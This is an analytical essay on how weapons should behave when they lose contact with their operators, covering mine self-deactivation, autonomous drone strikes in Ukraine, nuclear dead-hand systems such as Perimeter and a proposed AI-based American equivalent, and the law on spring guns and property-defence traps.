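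Self-deactivation normally relies on the mine's battery running down until the fuze can't fire. This is more dependable than a self-destruct mechanism, which has to destroy the mine at the right moment. If the battery dies early, the mine can't destroy itself, but it can't injure anyone either.

A battery that is too weak to fire a mine in January may recover some of its voltage as it warms in spring, so a good design drains the battery completely instead of waiting for it to fade.

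The two limits need very different amounts of testing. If 29 mines in a row destroy themselves on time, a tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10%. Showing with the same confidence that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days takes about 3,000 mines without a failure. A maker who has tested 300 mines and found none still working has shown only that the rate is probably below one in 100, which is ten times the permitted figure. Tests on a dry range also reveal little about mines that land in mud or snow.

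### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, is the main American policy on weapons that act without an operator. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected, from autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves. Under the 2012 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an unmanned machine must not become autonomous if the machine's communications degrade or fail, which means it must not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

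The directive also requires weapons to finish an attack within the time their commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing the engagement", as quoted in Robert Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (CNAS, 2021). If the link is down, the weapon can't get operator input, so its only option is to end the attack.

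These clauses forbid one class of weapon from choosing a new target but do not set its other default behaviours. They permit it to finish an attack on a target that a person selected. The clause on lost communications does not cover weapons that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous from the start, and the directive excludes land and sea mines. The directive also does not require a person to approve or supervise every attack. CNAS describes it as a set of broad policies plus a process by which senior officials approve or reject new weapons.

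The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the revision refined the definitions, strengthened testing and review, and kept the core requirement that commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The article criticises the directive for still being unclear about what counts as "appropriate", especially when an enemy is jamming.

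The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered another revision within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what safeguards would apply if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

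Other Pentagon documents favour more autonomy. Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine and the official's statement can both be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present, but a machine out of contact can't have a human in the loop.

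### When jamming is normal

A machine's default state usually matters only in rare failures, but jamming in Ukraine has made it matter more often. Small Wars Journal describes drones operating without a constant live link as fairly common there.

Suppose an army flies 100 armed drones and two lose contact. If the default is to return, the army loses two attacks, which it would hardly notice. If jamming cuts off 80, it loses 80 attacks, and the enemy has defeated most of the drones without shooting at them. If the default is instead to choose new targets, the danger to civilians grows in the same way, because 80 drones rather than two would be choosing targets without supervision. An army may have accepted that default when it expected only two drones to lose contact, so it should reconsider when jamming becomes routine.

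Jammers disrupt satellite navigation as well as the radio link. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is why the V2U, a Russian attack drone, navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the ground. A drone that navigates by camera does not necessarily choose whom to attack, and Outlook India (2026) says the same of drones that resist jamming by any means.

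Most armed drones in Ukraine that use image recognition do so only at the end of an attack. A person picks the target on a video screen, the software locks on, and the drone can finish the dive even if the video cuts out. The radio link is especially likely to fail at this stage because the drone is low, and hills or buildings block the signal. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, craigssmith recalls examining similar systems, which could keep operating under jamming and complete a strike once a person had chosen the target.

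Ukraine applies a similar rule to interceptors that hunt Shahed attack drones. Outlook India, citing the country's defence ministry, reports that an operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the interceptor can then complete it on its own. This is one of the better uses of such autonomy because the target has no crew and is already on its way to kill someone, although falling debris is still a danger.

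Armies can also protect the link between the machine and its operator. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers can't affect. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but if it holds, the operator stays in contact until impact.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that drones had killed Russian soldiers without anyone choosing the targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* says he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The drones were used in a 2024 trial, which Small Wars Journal places near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut.

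He said ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked what they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." He said there was no video either, and that everything the drones saw would be killed. His company has not repeated the trial.

The operators gave up their link to the drones on purpose, rather than losing it to a fault or enemy jamming, so the drones' default behaviour without a link had become the plan of attack.

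The evidence is thin. It comes from one man who makes drones and benefits if people believe they work. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, gives the death toll as at least two soldiers. Because the drones sent no video, that figure must have come from another source, such as someone watching from another aircraft or examining the site afterwards. A recording from such an aircraft would help settle whether the test happened as the drone maker described.

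Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. However, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has spoken of tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of systems that do select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from these tests. Testing a weapon is not the same as fielding it, but people in the test area face much the same danger.

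If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, his drones were confined to an area but apparently had no limit on whom they could target there. A medic, a soldier trying to surrender or a resident who had stayed behind would have been at risk. Some operators watching a video feed might have spared them.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. Ukrainian officials told the paper that people had sent the drone to the gas station and that its software then chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks.

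The officials' conclusion combines evidence of different strength.

| Finding | Who established it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya drones carried a small Nvidia computer | Reporters photographed one in each of two drones, and Nvidia recognised the model | The drones could analyse images on board |
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator | Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage | Nobody was steering |
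| The group of about six drones sent no radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officials | Nobody was watching live video |
| The computer held pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian experts, who could read it because it was not encrypted | The drone could find its way without satellites |
| The code listed types of object to attack | The same experts | The software could pick a target |
| The fatal drone was going for propane tanks | Officials' inference from the other findings | Software made the final choice |

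Meduza notes that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and that the two drones reporters saw were among those that had struck the city or failed to explode.

The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was in control, but much weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, because a drone can fly to a fixed point on a stored map. The claim that it chose its target depends mainly on its code, and the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of that code. Independent engineers could test the description if they could read the code from the fatal drone. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account, according to Outlook India.

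Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a fully autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* fairly treats the missing antennas, together with the computers, as one indication of autonomy among others.

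Even if the officials are right about the software, a navigation failure may have killed these people, rather than the software's choice of target. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way in, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the building or turned away, although pilots hit buildings too. A person also decided to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, and better target recognition would not have corrected that decision.

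The drones that failed to explode also show why an army might want its machines to self-destruct. Ukrainian experts recovered the maps and the target list from the surviving computers, and the city could use what they learned. Tom's Hardware reports that people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and that the city's defences now include about 240 miles of netting. Whether the sheets protect anyone depends on what the drone does when it can't find a tank. If it hits the nearest similar object by default, the sheets may only move the explosion to another building.

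### Why armies want to continue without a link

Jamming is a cheap defence against weapons that stop when they lose contact, because one jammer can defeat any number of drones within its range. Constant radio contact also helps the enemy find the operators, who have to transmit to control their drones.

The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each warhead finds and attacks a vehicle within seconds. Work argues in the CNAS paper that requiring a person to approve or stop each one would take 40 operators. He thinks a rule of constant supervision would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which miss more often and kill more bystanders.

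He also disputes that an attack is always safer when a person is in contact with the machine. In an analysis of operations in Afghanistan, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people had made most of those identifications. This is a strong argument for giving operators better recognition software but a weaker one for removing them, because it doesn't show that software alone would have made fewer mistakes in the same places.

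Most of Work's examples also involve very little time between the decision and the attack. A person picks a particular group of tanks, and the warheads attack seconds later, before much can change. That short delay makes the CBU-105 acceptable, so the argument does not extend to a drone that searches for half an hour.

The objections grow stronger the longer a machine operates without contact. Scharre argues that controlling an autonomous machine requires predicting what it will do and correcting it when it does something else. Once the link is lost, no one can correct the machine, so control depends on prediction alone. Prediction is hardest in war, because the enemy tries to create situations that the designers did not expect. Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which many weapons with the same fault attack their own side before anyone can stop them.

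Software that keeps learning in service is even harder to predict. Ayeza Areej acknowledges in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security News Wire) that neither the Bakhmut drones nor the Zaporizhzhia drone is known to have learned this way. An army loses little by switching off learning in drones that fly only once.

Losing the link also makes it harder to find out what happened. A drone under an operator's control leaves video and a log, but a drone without a link normally destroys its record when it explodes. Small Wars Journal warns that this makes unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming cuts a drone off, people can be held responsible only for what they put into it before launch, and that nobody chose the three victims in Zaporizhzhia. He wants a treaty, which states were due to consider in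 Geneva in November 2026.

In the Zaporizhzhia case, his argument about responsibility is weaker than it looks, because the people who launched the drone knew it was going to a gas station and can answer for that without having seen the victims. The argument is stronger when someone sends a drone to a battlefield with permission to attack military trucks and the drone hits an ambulance 20 minutes later.

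### Limits on area, time and type of target

A military can let a machine that loses contact keep operating within limits that people set before launch, rather than stop at once or attack without limits. The United States has done this for decades. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was an anchored deep-water mine containing a torpedo. It used sonar to detect submarines and filter out surface ships, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Civilians don't travel in the deep sea, so the mine could operate unsupervised with little risk to anyone but the enemy.

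The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), of the early 1980s, flew to where an enemy ship was supposed to be and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached in the meantime. It was never used in combat. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for finding hidden missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never deployed it because leaders worried that it would hit the wrong thing, especially on longer or wider searches. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have added cost and given the enemy another weakness to attack.

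A weapon that searches a larger area is more likely to attack a civilian vehicle by mistake. As a rough calculation, suppose an area has five civilian trucks per square mile and the software mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher. A weapon that searches one square mile and finds no real target has about a 0.5% chance of attacking a civilian truck. If it searches 62 square miles with the same software, it passes 310 trucks and the chance rises to about 27%.

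Even when a person has chosen the target, the risk to civilians grows with the time since the operator last saw it. At a junction where a civilian vehicle arrives on average every 20 minutes, the chance of one arriving within 30 seconds of the operator's last look is about 2.5%, and within ten minutes it is 39%. Letting a drone finish its final dive without a link is therefore much easier to defend than letting it fly for ten minutes to the same target.

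Limiting a machine to certain types of target helps if those types are nearly always military, as submarines, tanks and air-defence radars are. It helps much less with trucks, which civilians also drive. It helps least with people, because a soldier and a farmer may look alike to a camera, and a soldier who has surrendered looks almost the same as one who hasn't.

The Zaporizhzhia drone, as officials describe it, had all three kinds of limit. Its operators gave it one place to search and one kind of object to look for, and its short flight limited the time. The limits didn't protect anyone because the place was a gas station and the object was a fuel tank. An army therefore also has to ask who is likely to be near the permitted targets, and whether it would approve the attack with a person at the controls.

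Jamming can also defeat an area limit, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its permitted area. The drone therefore needs a second way of finding its position, and it should disarm if it can no longer determine where it is. A time limit is more robust because a clock needs no outside signal. The designer can wire the clock to cut the warhead's power when the time runs out, whatever the targeting software is doing. For a drone over a town, the limit should be seconds after the last contact, far less than the hour that the 1907 convention allows a drifting mine.

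## When would anyone want a system that fails deadly?

A government might want a fail-deadly weapon if it fears that an enemy could kill its leaders before they can order retaliation. If the weapon would strike back anyway, the enemy gains much less by killing them. This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for nuclear weapons, but it works badly for guns and traps that protect buildings, because many of the people they would hit never chose to attack anything.

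### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use and must never work otherwise. Strategists call these two demands "always" and "never". Almost anything that helps with one makes the other harder to meet. Permissive action links help with "never" but make "always" somewhat harder to meet. Spreading weapons among more submarines and trucks does the opposite, because it helps some weapons survive an attack but also gives more crews a weapon to lose or misuse.

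The record on "never" is good so far. The United States has had about three dozen nuclear weapons accidents since 1950, and none caused a nuclear explosion, according to *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a War on the Rocks article by the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. They credit redundant safety features. No country has a comparable record on "always", because no country has ever ordered nuclear retaliation.

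### Positive control

The American rule for bombers at their fail-safe point, known as "positive control", put preventing an unauthorised attack ahead of guaranteeing an ordered one. Crews went on only if ordered to, so they would have turned back if their radio broke, the message was garbled or headquarters was destroyed.

If nuclear forces need an order to launch, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying the headquarters first. The United States mostly responded by making the order harder to block. It kept a general in the air in a command aircraft around the clock from 1961 to 1990, and it put radio transmitters on a few missiles so that they could broadcast launch orders from high altitude. President Eisenhower also gave some senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Advance permission made retaliation more likely, but a commander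 with a broken telephone line might have thought he had the authority to start a nuclear war.

Some early B-52 bombers also carried a fail-deadly device. War on the Rocks describes it as a dead man's switch that would detonate the bombs if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. A bomber that could turn back harmlessly if it lost contact could therefore also explode if it was shot down. If a crew had left the device on during the flight home, an ordinary crash could have caused a nuclear explosion.

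### Letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. The crew locks it in a safe. The commander opens the letter only if a series of checks suggests that an attack has destroyed the British government. It may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

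The crew can launch without a code from shore, because otherwise the letters would be useless. Britain therefore relies on the crews' discipline, while the United States relies partly on locks.

These letters are fail-deadly only if they order retaliation, and an enemy can't find out whether they do. The submarine is also hard to find, so its commander can spend hours or days checking whether London has been destroyed or the radio has failed. This makes the commander much less likely to act on a false alarm than one who has only minutes to decide.

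### What was automatic in Perimeter?

Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the leadership. Most of the more detailed accounts say that people switch it on in a crisis and that officers in a bunker make the final decision, though people often describe it as a machine that would destroy the United States by itself.

| Step | Automatic or human? | Basis |
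|---|---|---|
| Switching the system on | Human: Soviet leaders, in a crisis | Lowther and McGiffin |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | Automatic: ground shock, light and air pressure | Beudot |
| Checking the line to the General Staff | Automatic | HFUnderground |
| Deciding to launch | Human, according to most accounts | Several, which disagree about how many officers |
| Sending launch codes from command missiles | Automatic once the officers have acted | Beudot |
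| Launching the surviving missiles | Automatic, even if their crews are dead | Beudot |

Beudot writes in the history article *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three duty officers waited in the bunker. The command missiles would climb about 30 miles and broadcast codes to every surviving long-range missile.

The check on the line to the General Staff is the most important safeguard against a mistake. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, the system would shut down if the line still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further sign of attack. If the line was dead, authority to launch would pass at once to whoever was in the bunker. A cut cable alone should not start a war, because the sensors must also have detected nuclear explosions.

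In a later article, Lowther and McGiffin describe a more dangerous version of the system. Once activated, it treats loss of contact as proof that the leaders are dead and launches the command missiles. They mention neither the explosion sensors nor the officers. If they are right, a communications failure during a crisis could have triggered a launch.

The evidence is not strong enough to rule this out. Much of it comes from a few retired officers, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, and from an article in Wired by the journalist Nicholas Thompson. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which summarised that article, called the system "alleged" and said one man made the final decision. HFUnderground's description seems to follow the same article, so their agreement adds little. Beudot says Perimeter came online in 1985, while The Citizen's *Dead Hand's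 nuclear revenge*, a newspaper opinion piece, says it was on duty in 1983. They may be counting different stages of its introduction.

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter still worked and had improved. He was in a position to know, but Russia benefits if its enemies believe this, whether or not it is true. Design documents or test records would be better evidence than another interview.

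The officers in the bunker make Perimeter safer but less certain to retaliate, because they could refuse to launch if they doubted the instruments or saw no point in killing millions of people after their own country was gone.

### How much retaliation does deterrence need?

Suppose an attacker gains G if no retaliation follows and loses L if it does, both compared with not attacking. If the chance of retaliation is r, an attack is worth (1 − r)G − rL on average. A rational attacker holds back when this is negative, which happens when

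r > G / (G + L)

If an attacker would lose nine times as much from retaliation as it would gain from an unanswered attack, the threat should deter it when the chance of retaliation is above 10%. If it would lose 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%. Most governments would probably put the loss of their major cities at far more than nine times anything they could win, so even a rather unreliable threat should deter them.

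If a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an enemy, the case for an automatic system is weaker. Suppose an enemy thinks there is an 80% chance that a British submarine survives and can fire, and a 50% chance that the prime minister's letter on board orders it to. The chance of retaliation is then 40%, four times what is needed to deter the enemy. A machine that raised the chance to 99% would add nothing. It would matter only to a country whose chance of retaliating was below 10%, for example because all its weapons were in a few known places and needed an order from one headquarters.

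The formula uses the attacker's estimate of r, even if that estimate is wrong. A writer who had spoken with Yarynich reported in West Hawaii Today (2012) that he called it "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, since a retaliatory system deters only enemies who know about it. A secret system carries the same risk of an accident without deterring anyone.

The model also assumes that the attacker can stay at peace by doing nothing. In a crisis, a government may think it is about to be attacked. If it expects to lose W by waiting, the threshold rises to (G + W) / (G + L). With L at nine times G and W at four times G, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. If W is as large as L, no chance of retaliation is high enough, because the attacker expects to lose as much by waiting. A reliable threat of retaliation can't reduce the government's fear of being attacked, and visibly switching on a doomsday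 system might even convince it that an attack is coming.

### The cost of a false trigger

A system that can launch missiles without the leadership may also launch them when nobody has attacked. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. At 1% a year it is about 39%.

If an accidental launch would be as bad as a deliberate attack, a fail-deadly system is worth having only when it lowers the yearly chance of deliberate attack by more than the yearly chance of a false trigger. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of a surprise attack is one in 2,000 can't justify a system with a one in 1,000 yearly chance of misfiring, even if it would prevent every attack.

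Leaving the system off in peacetime greatly reduces the risk. If it runs for one week a year and errors are no more likely that week than in any other, the risk over 50 years falls from 5% to about 0.1%. But that week would probably be in a crisis, when jamming, moving forces and cut cables are more common. If errors are ten times as likely in a crisis, the risk is about 1%.

The best argument for Perimeter is that it might prevent false launches. Leaders who expect to die within minutes are under pressure to fire as soon as a warning arrives, and the warning may be wrong, as a Soviet satellite warning was in 1983. If they trust a system to retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether any missiles land. Suppose this cuts the yearly chance of launching on a false warning from 0.2% to 0.05%, while the system adds a 0.1% chance of a false launch of its own. The total then falls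 to 0.15%. The real figures are unknown. Perimeter has gone about 40 years without a false launch, but this shows only that the yearly chance is probably below 7%, and it is weaker evidence if the system was off for most of that time.

### An American dead hand?

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a similar system based on artificial intelligence. They argued that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might take six minutes.

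They considered three other answers and saw serious drawbacks in each: forces that could survive a first strike and still respond, a policy of attacking first on strong warning, and weapons close enough to Russia and China to put those countries under the same pressure. Their fourth option was a system that would detect an attack, pick one of the responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. They admitted that artificial intelligence often fails and that there are no practice games from which it could learn to handle a nuclear war. They also said that choosing among the options was not their main concern.

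O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was not new, since Soviet submarines could have fired cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is also slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, which gives the president more time. American missile submarines are always at sea, so no strike on Washington or the land bases would destroy every weapon.

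O'Brien's other objection is stronger. An enemy would feed false data to the sensors before a war and destroy many of the sensors at its start, so the software would have to decide when its information was least reliable. A player of the board game Go can always see where the pieces are, so the championship-level Go program that Lowther and McGiffin mentioned does not face this problem. O'Brien would use software to sort intelligence for human analysts. He suggested mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or letters of last resort for American submarines.

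Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin published a more detailed design. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out the choice itself. The president would switch to automatic only in a crisis and would tell the enemy, which meets Yarynich's objection about secrecy. The manual mode could be useful because the president may have less than ten minutes to decide and, they write, does not take part in the exercises.

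To prevent false alarms, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed. But if they disagreed after an attack had killed the president, the system would depend on the person it was meant to replace. Algorithms trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes.

A more important difference is that Perimeter, by most accounts, waits until nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet soil, while their American system in automatic mode would respond to incoming weapons. It could therefore fire on a false warning like the one in 1983. A system that reacts only to explosions loses some of its own missiles but has much better evidence of an attack.

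| Arrangement | What leads to a launch | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control of bombers | An order to go on | The president |
| British letters of last resort | Lost contact, then the commander's checks | The prime minister in advance, or the commander |
| Perimeter, by most accounts | Nuclear explosions and a dead line to the General Staff | Officers in a bunker |
| American proposal in automatic mode | Detection of incoming weapons | The president in advance, with software choosing the matching response |

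### What nuclear states have said about human control

No nuclear-armed state has publicly endorsed letting software decide to launch. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a November 2024 commitment by China and the United States to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also cites a French and British policy of keeping humans involved in all actions critical to such decisions.

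The nuclear states were less willing to accept a general rule. The resolution demands human control over nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to declare that software will not start decisions on using nuclear weapons. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia said that the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. The American, British and French governments objected that the text left out the benefits of artificial intelligence.

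Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that artificial intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi more vaguely, as wanting AI to stay under human control. Nuclear launch is presumably a major military action, but neither account mentions it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control, but all nine nuclear states had boycotted the meeting (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of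 AI use, urges nuclear nations*, 2026).

"Human control" could cover nearly every arrangement in the table, since an officer in a bunker and a president who chose a response two years earlier are both human. Promises about artificial intelligence barely apply to a dead hand that follows fixed rules, as Perimeter apparently does. A useful promise would require a person to decide after the attack, with current information and enough time to refuse.

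### Do guards, fences and traps deter in the same way?

A warehouse owner might reason like a nuclear planner and install a gun that fires when the power fails, to deter burglars from cutting the power. The deterrence formula seems to support this, since a burglar would lose far more by being shot than he would gain from a vanload of televisions.

But deterrence works only on someone who knows about the threat, understands it and is free to stay away. A hidden trap deters nobody until it has hurt someone and the news has spread. A warning sign deters a burglar who reads it, but not a small child, a confused pensioner or someone lost in the dark. Firefighters may read it and go in anyway, because they think someone is inside. A gun that fires when the power fails is most likely to go off during a storm or a fire, when rescuers are most likely to come.

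A good warning sign can also raise the share of victims who are harmless. Suppose that over many years 20 burglars and two harmless people would enter an unmarked building. A trap would hit all 22, so one victim in 11 would be harmless. If a sign kept out 18 of the burglars but neither of the harmless people, the trap would hit four people, half of them harmless.

Nuclear planners have a justification for fail-deadly systems that a warehouse owner lacks. If a country's government is destroyed, no higher authority will punish the attacker, whereas a burglar who gets away tonight can still be arrested next week. If a burglar would gain £1,000 and values being caught as a loss of £9,000, a 10% chance of arrest is enough to deter the burglary. A camera with its own battery and an alarm that sounds when the power is cut may provide that chance without shooting anyone, and courts are far more tolerant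 of cameras than of spring guns.

Owners can also lower G by making what they protect useless to a thief. Some security firms carry banknotes in boxes that stain the money with dye if someone forces them open. The box is designed to fail destructively, which deters thieves because they know they can't spend the stained notes. If the dye is released by mistake, it ruins some banknotes. Nuclear locks that wreck the weapon when someone tampers with it work on the same principle.

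A lethal prison fence comes closer to meeting the conditions for deterrence, because the people inside know about it and ordinary fences keep out most passers-by, though it still kills people who touch it by accident. Landmines meet those conditions less well. A marked minefield can deter an army during a war, but a government cannot switch off simple mines when it makes peace, and the warning signs usually rot while the mines can still explode.

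## What do the law and international rules require?

In England and the United States, a property owner may not set a device to injure someone he would have no right to injure in person. Courts and legislatures established this rule for guns wired to doors, and the same reasoning applies to an automatic stunner. Safety regulations on how machines must behave when they fail generally exempt weapons. No treaty has been written specifically for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

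### Spring guns in English law

Spring guns fire when somebody walks into a wire or opens a door. English landowners set them against poachers in the early nineteenth century, and for a time the courts allowed it.

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a landowner had set spring guns in a wood and put up boards warning of them. A man who went in to gather nuts knew the guns were there, though not exactly where, and one of them shot him. The Court of King's Bench refused him compensation because he had knowingly taken the risk.

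In 1827 the British Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun, man trap or other "engine" capable of killing or seriously injuring a trespasser. Section 31 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861 replaced that statute and is still in force, with a maximum sentence of five years. A warning sign is no defence. An owner who takes over a property and knowingly leaves someone else's trap in place also commits the offence. The Act exempts ordinary vermin traps and devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

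The shooting in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) happened before the 1827 statute. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden some way from his house, and set a spring gun there after a theft. He put up no warning because he wanted to catch the thief. When a neighbour's peahen strayed into the garden, a 19-year-old climbed the wall to fetch it and the gun shot him in the leg. The Court of Common Pleas awarded him damages. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott*, thought the missing notice was decisive, since a gun that nobody knows about can't deter anyone and can only injure them.

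The 1861 wording is hard to apply to some modern devices. In *R v Munks* (1963), an English court held that an "engine" had to be a mechanical contrivance, so a man who had wired part of his house to the mains to shock people had not set one. A sentry gun would surely count as an engine, but a bare electrified door frame apparently does not. Someone who electrified a door frame could still be guilty of other offences of causing injury.

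### Katko and Ceballos

Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that people had broken into repeatedly for about ten years. They boarded up windows and put up "no trespass" signs. In 1967 they fixed a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door, but no sign mentioned the gun. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion.

Marvin Katko, who had come looking for old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of the bone and flesh of his lower leg. He pleaded guilty to a minor theft and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $30,000, including $10,000 in punitive damages.

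In *Katko v Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of damages to a trespasser shot by a spring gun in an unoccupied farmhouse. An owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone, either directly or through a device, merely to keep a trespasser or thief out of an unoccupied building. The exception is when the intruder is committing a violent crime or endangering human life, because the owner could then have used that force in person.

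One judge dissented because he thought the jury should have had to decide whether the Brineys meant to injure an intruder or only to frighten him. He also objected to awarding punitive damages to a man who had been stealing at the time. That objection is reasonable. His point about intent is weaker, because a loaded shotgun aimed at the legs of whoever opens the door is likely to injure that person, not just frighten them.

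After thieves took some of his tools and somebody tried to force his garage lock, Don Ceballos of San Anselmo, California, mounted a pistol inside the garage and wired it to the door. Two unarmed boys aged 15 and 16 opened the door while he was out, and the pistol shot the older one in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

In *People v Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court first applied the in-person test. Ceballos would not have been entitled to shoot the boys if he had been standing in the garage, because they threatened nobody's life. That was enough to uphold the conviction, but the court also rejected the in-person test as a defence to a criminal charge involving a deadly device. It reasoned that such devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers, whereas a person who is present may realise that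 deadly force is unnecessary.

This second point changes the result in some cases. Suppose that one in 50 people who force a garage door at night means to kill the owner. Under the in-person test alone, an owner whose spring gun happened to shoot the killer would go free, although he had accepted that it would shoot any of the other 49 too. Under *Ceballos*, he is guilty whoever opens the door.

### Less-lethal devices, warnings and fences

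Both cases concerned guns. For milder devices, the clearest guide is the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws. It allows a device to protect property if three conditions hold:

- Its designer did not mean it to cause death or serious injury, and its owner does not know of a substantial risk that it will.
- Using it is reasonable in the circumstances.
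- It is a type that people customarily use for the purpose, or the owner has taken reasonable care to warn likely intruders.

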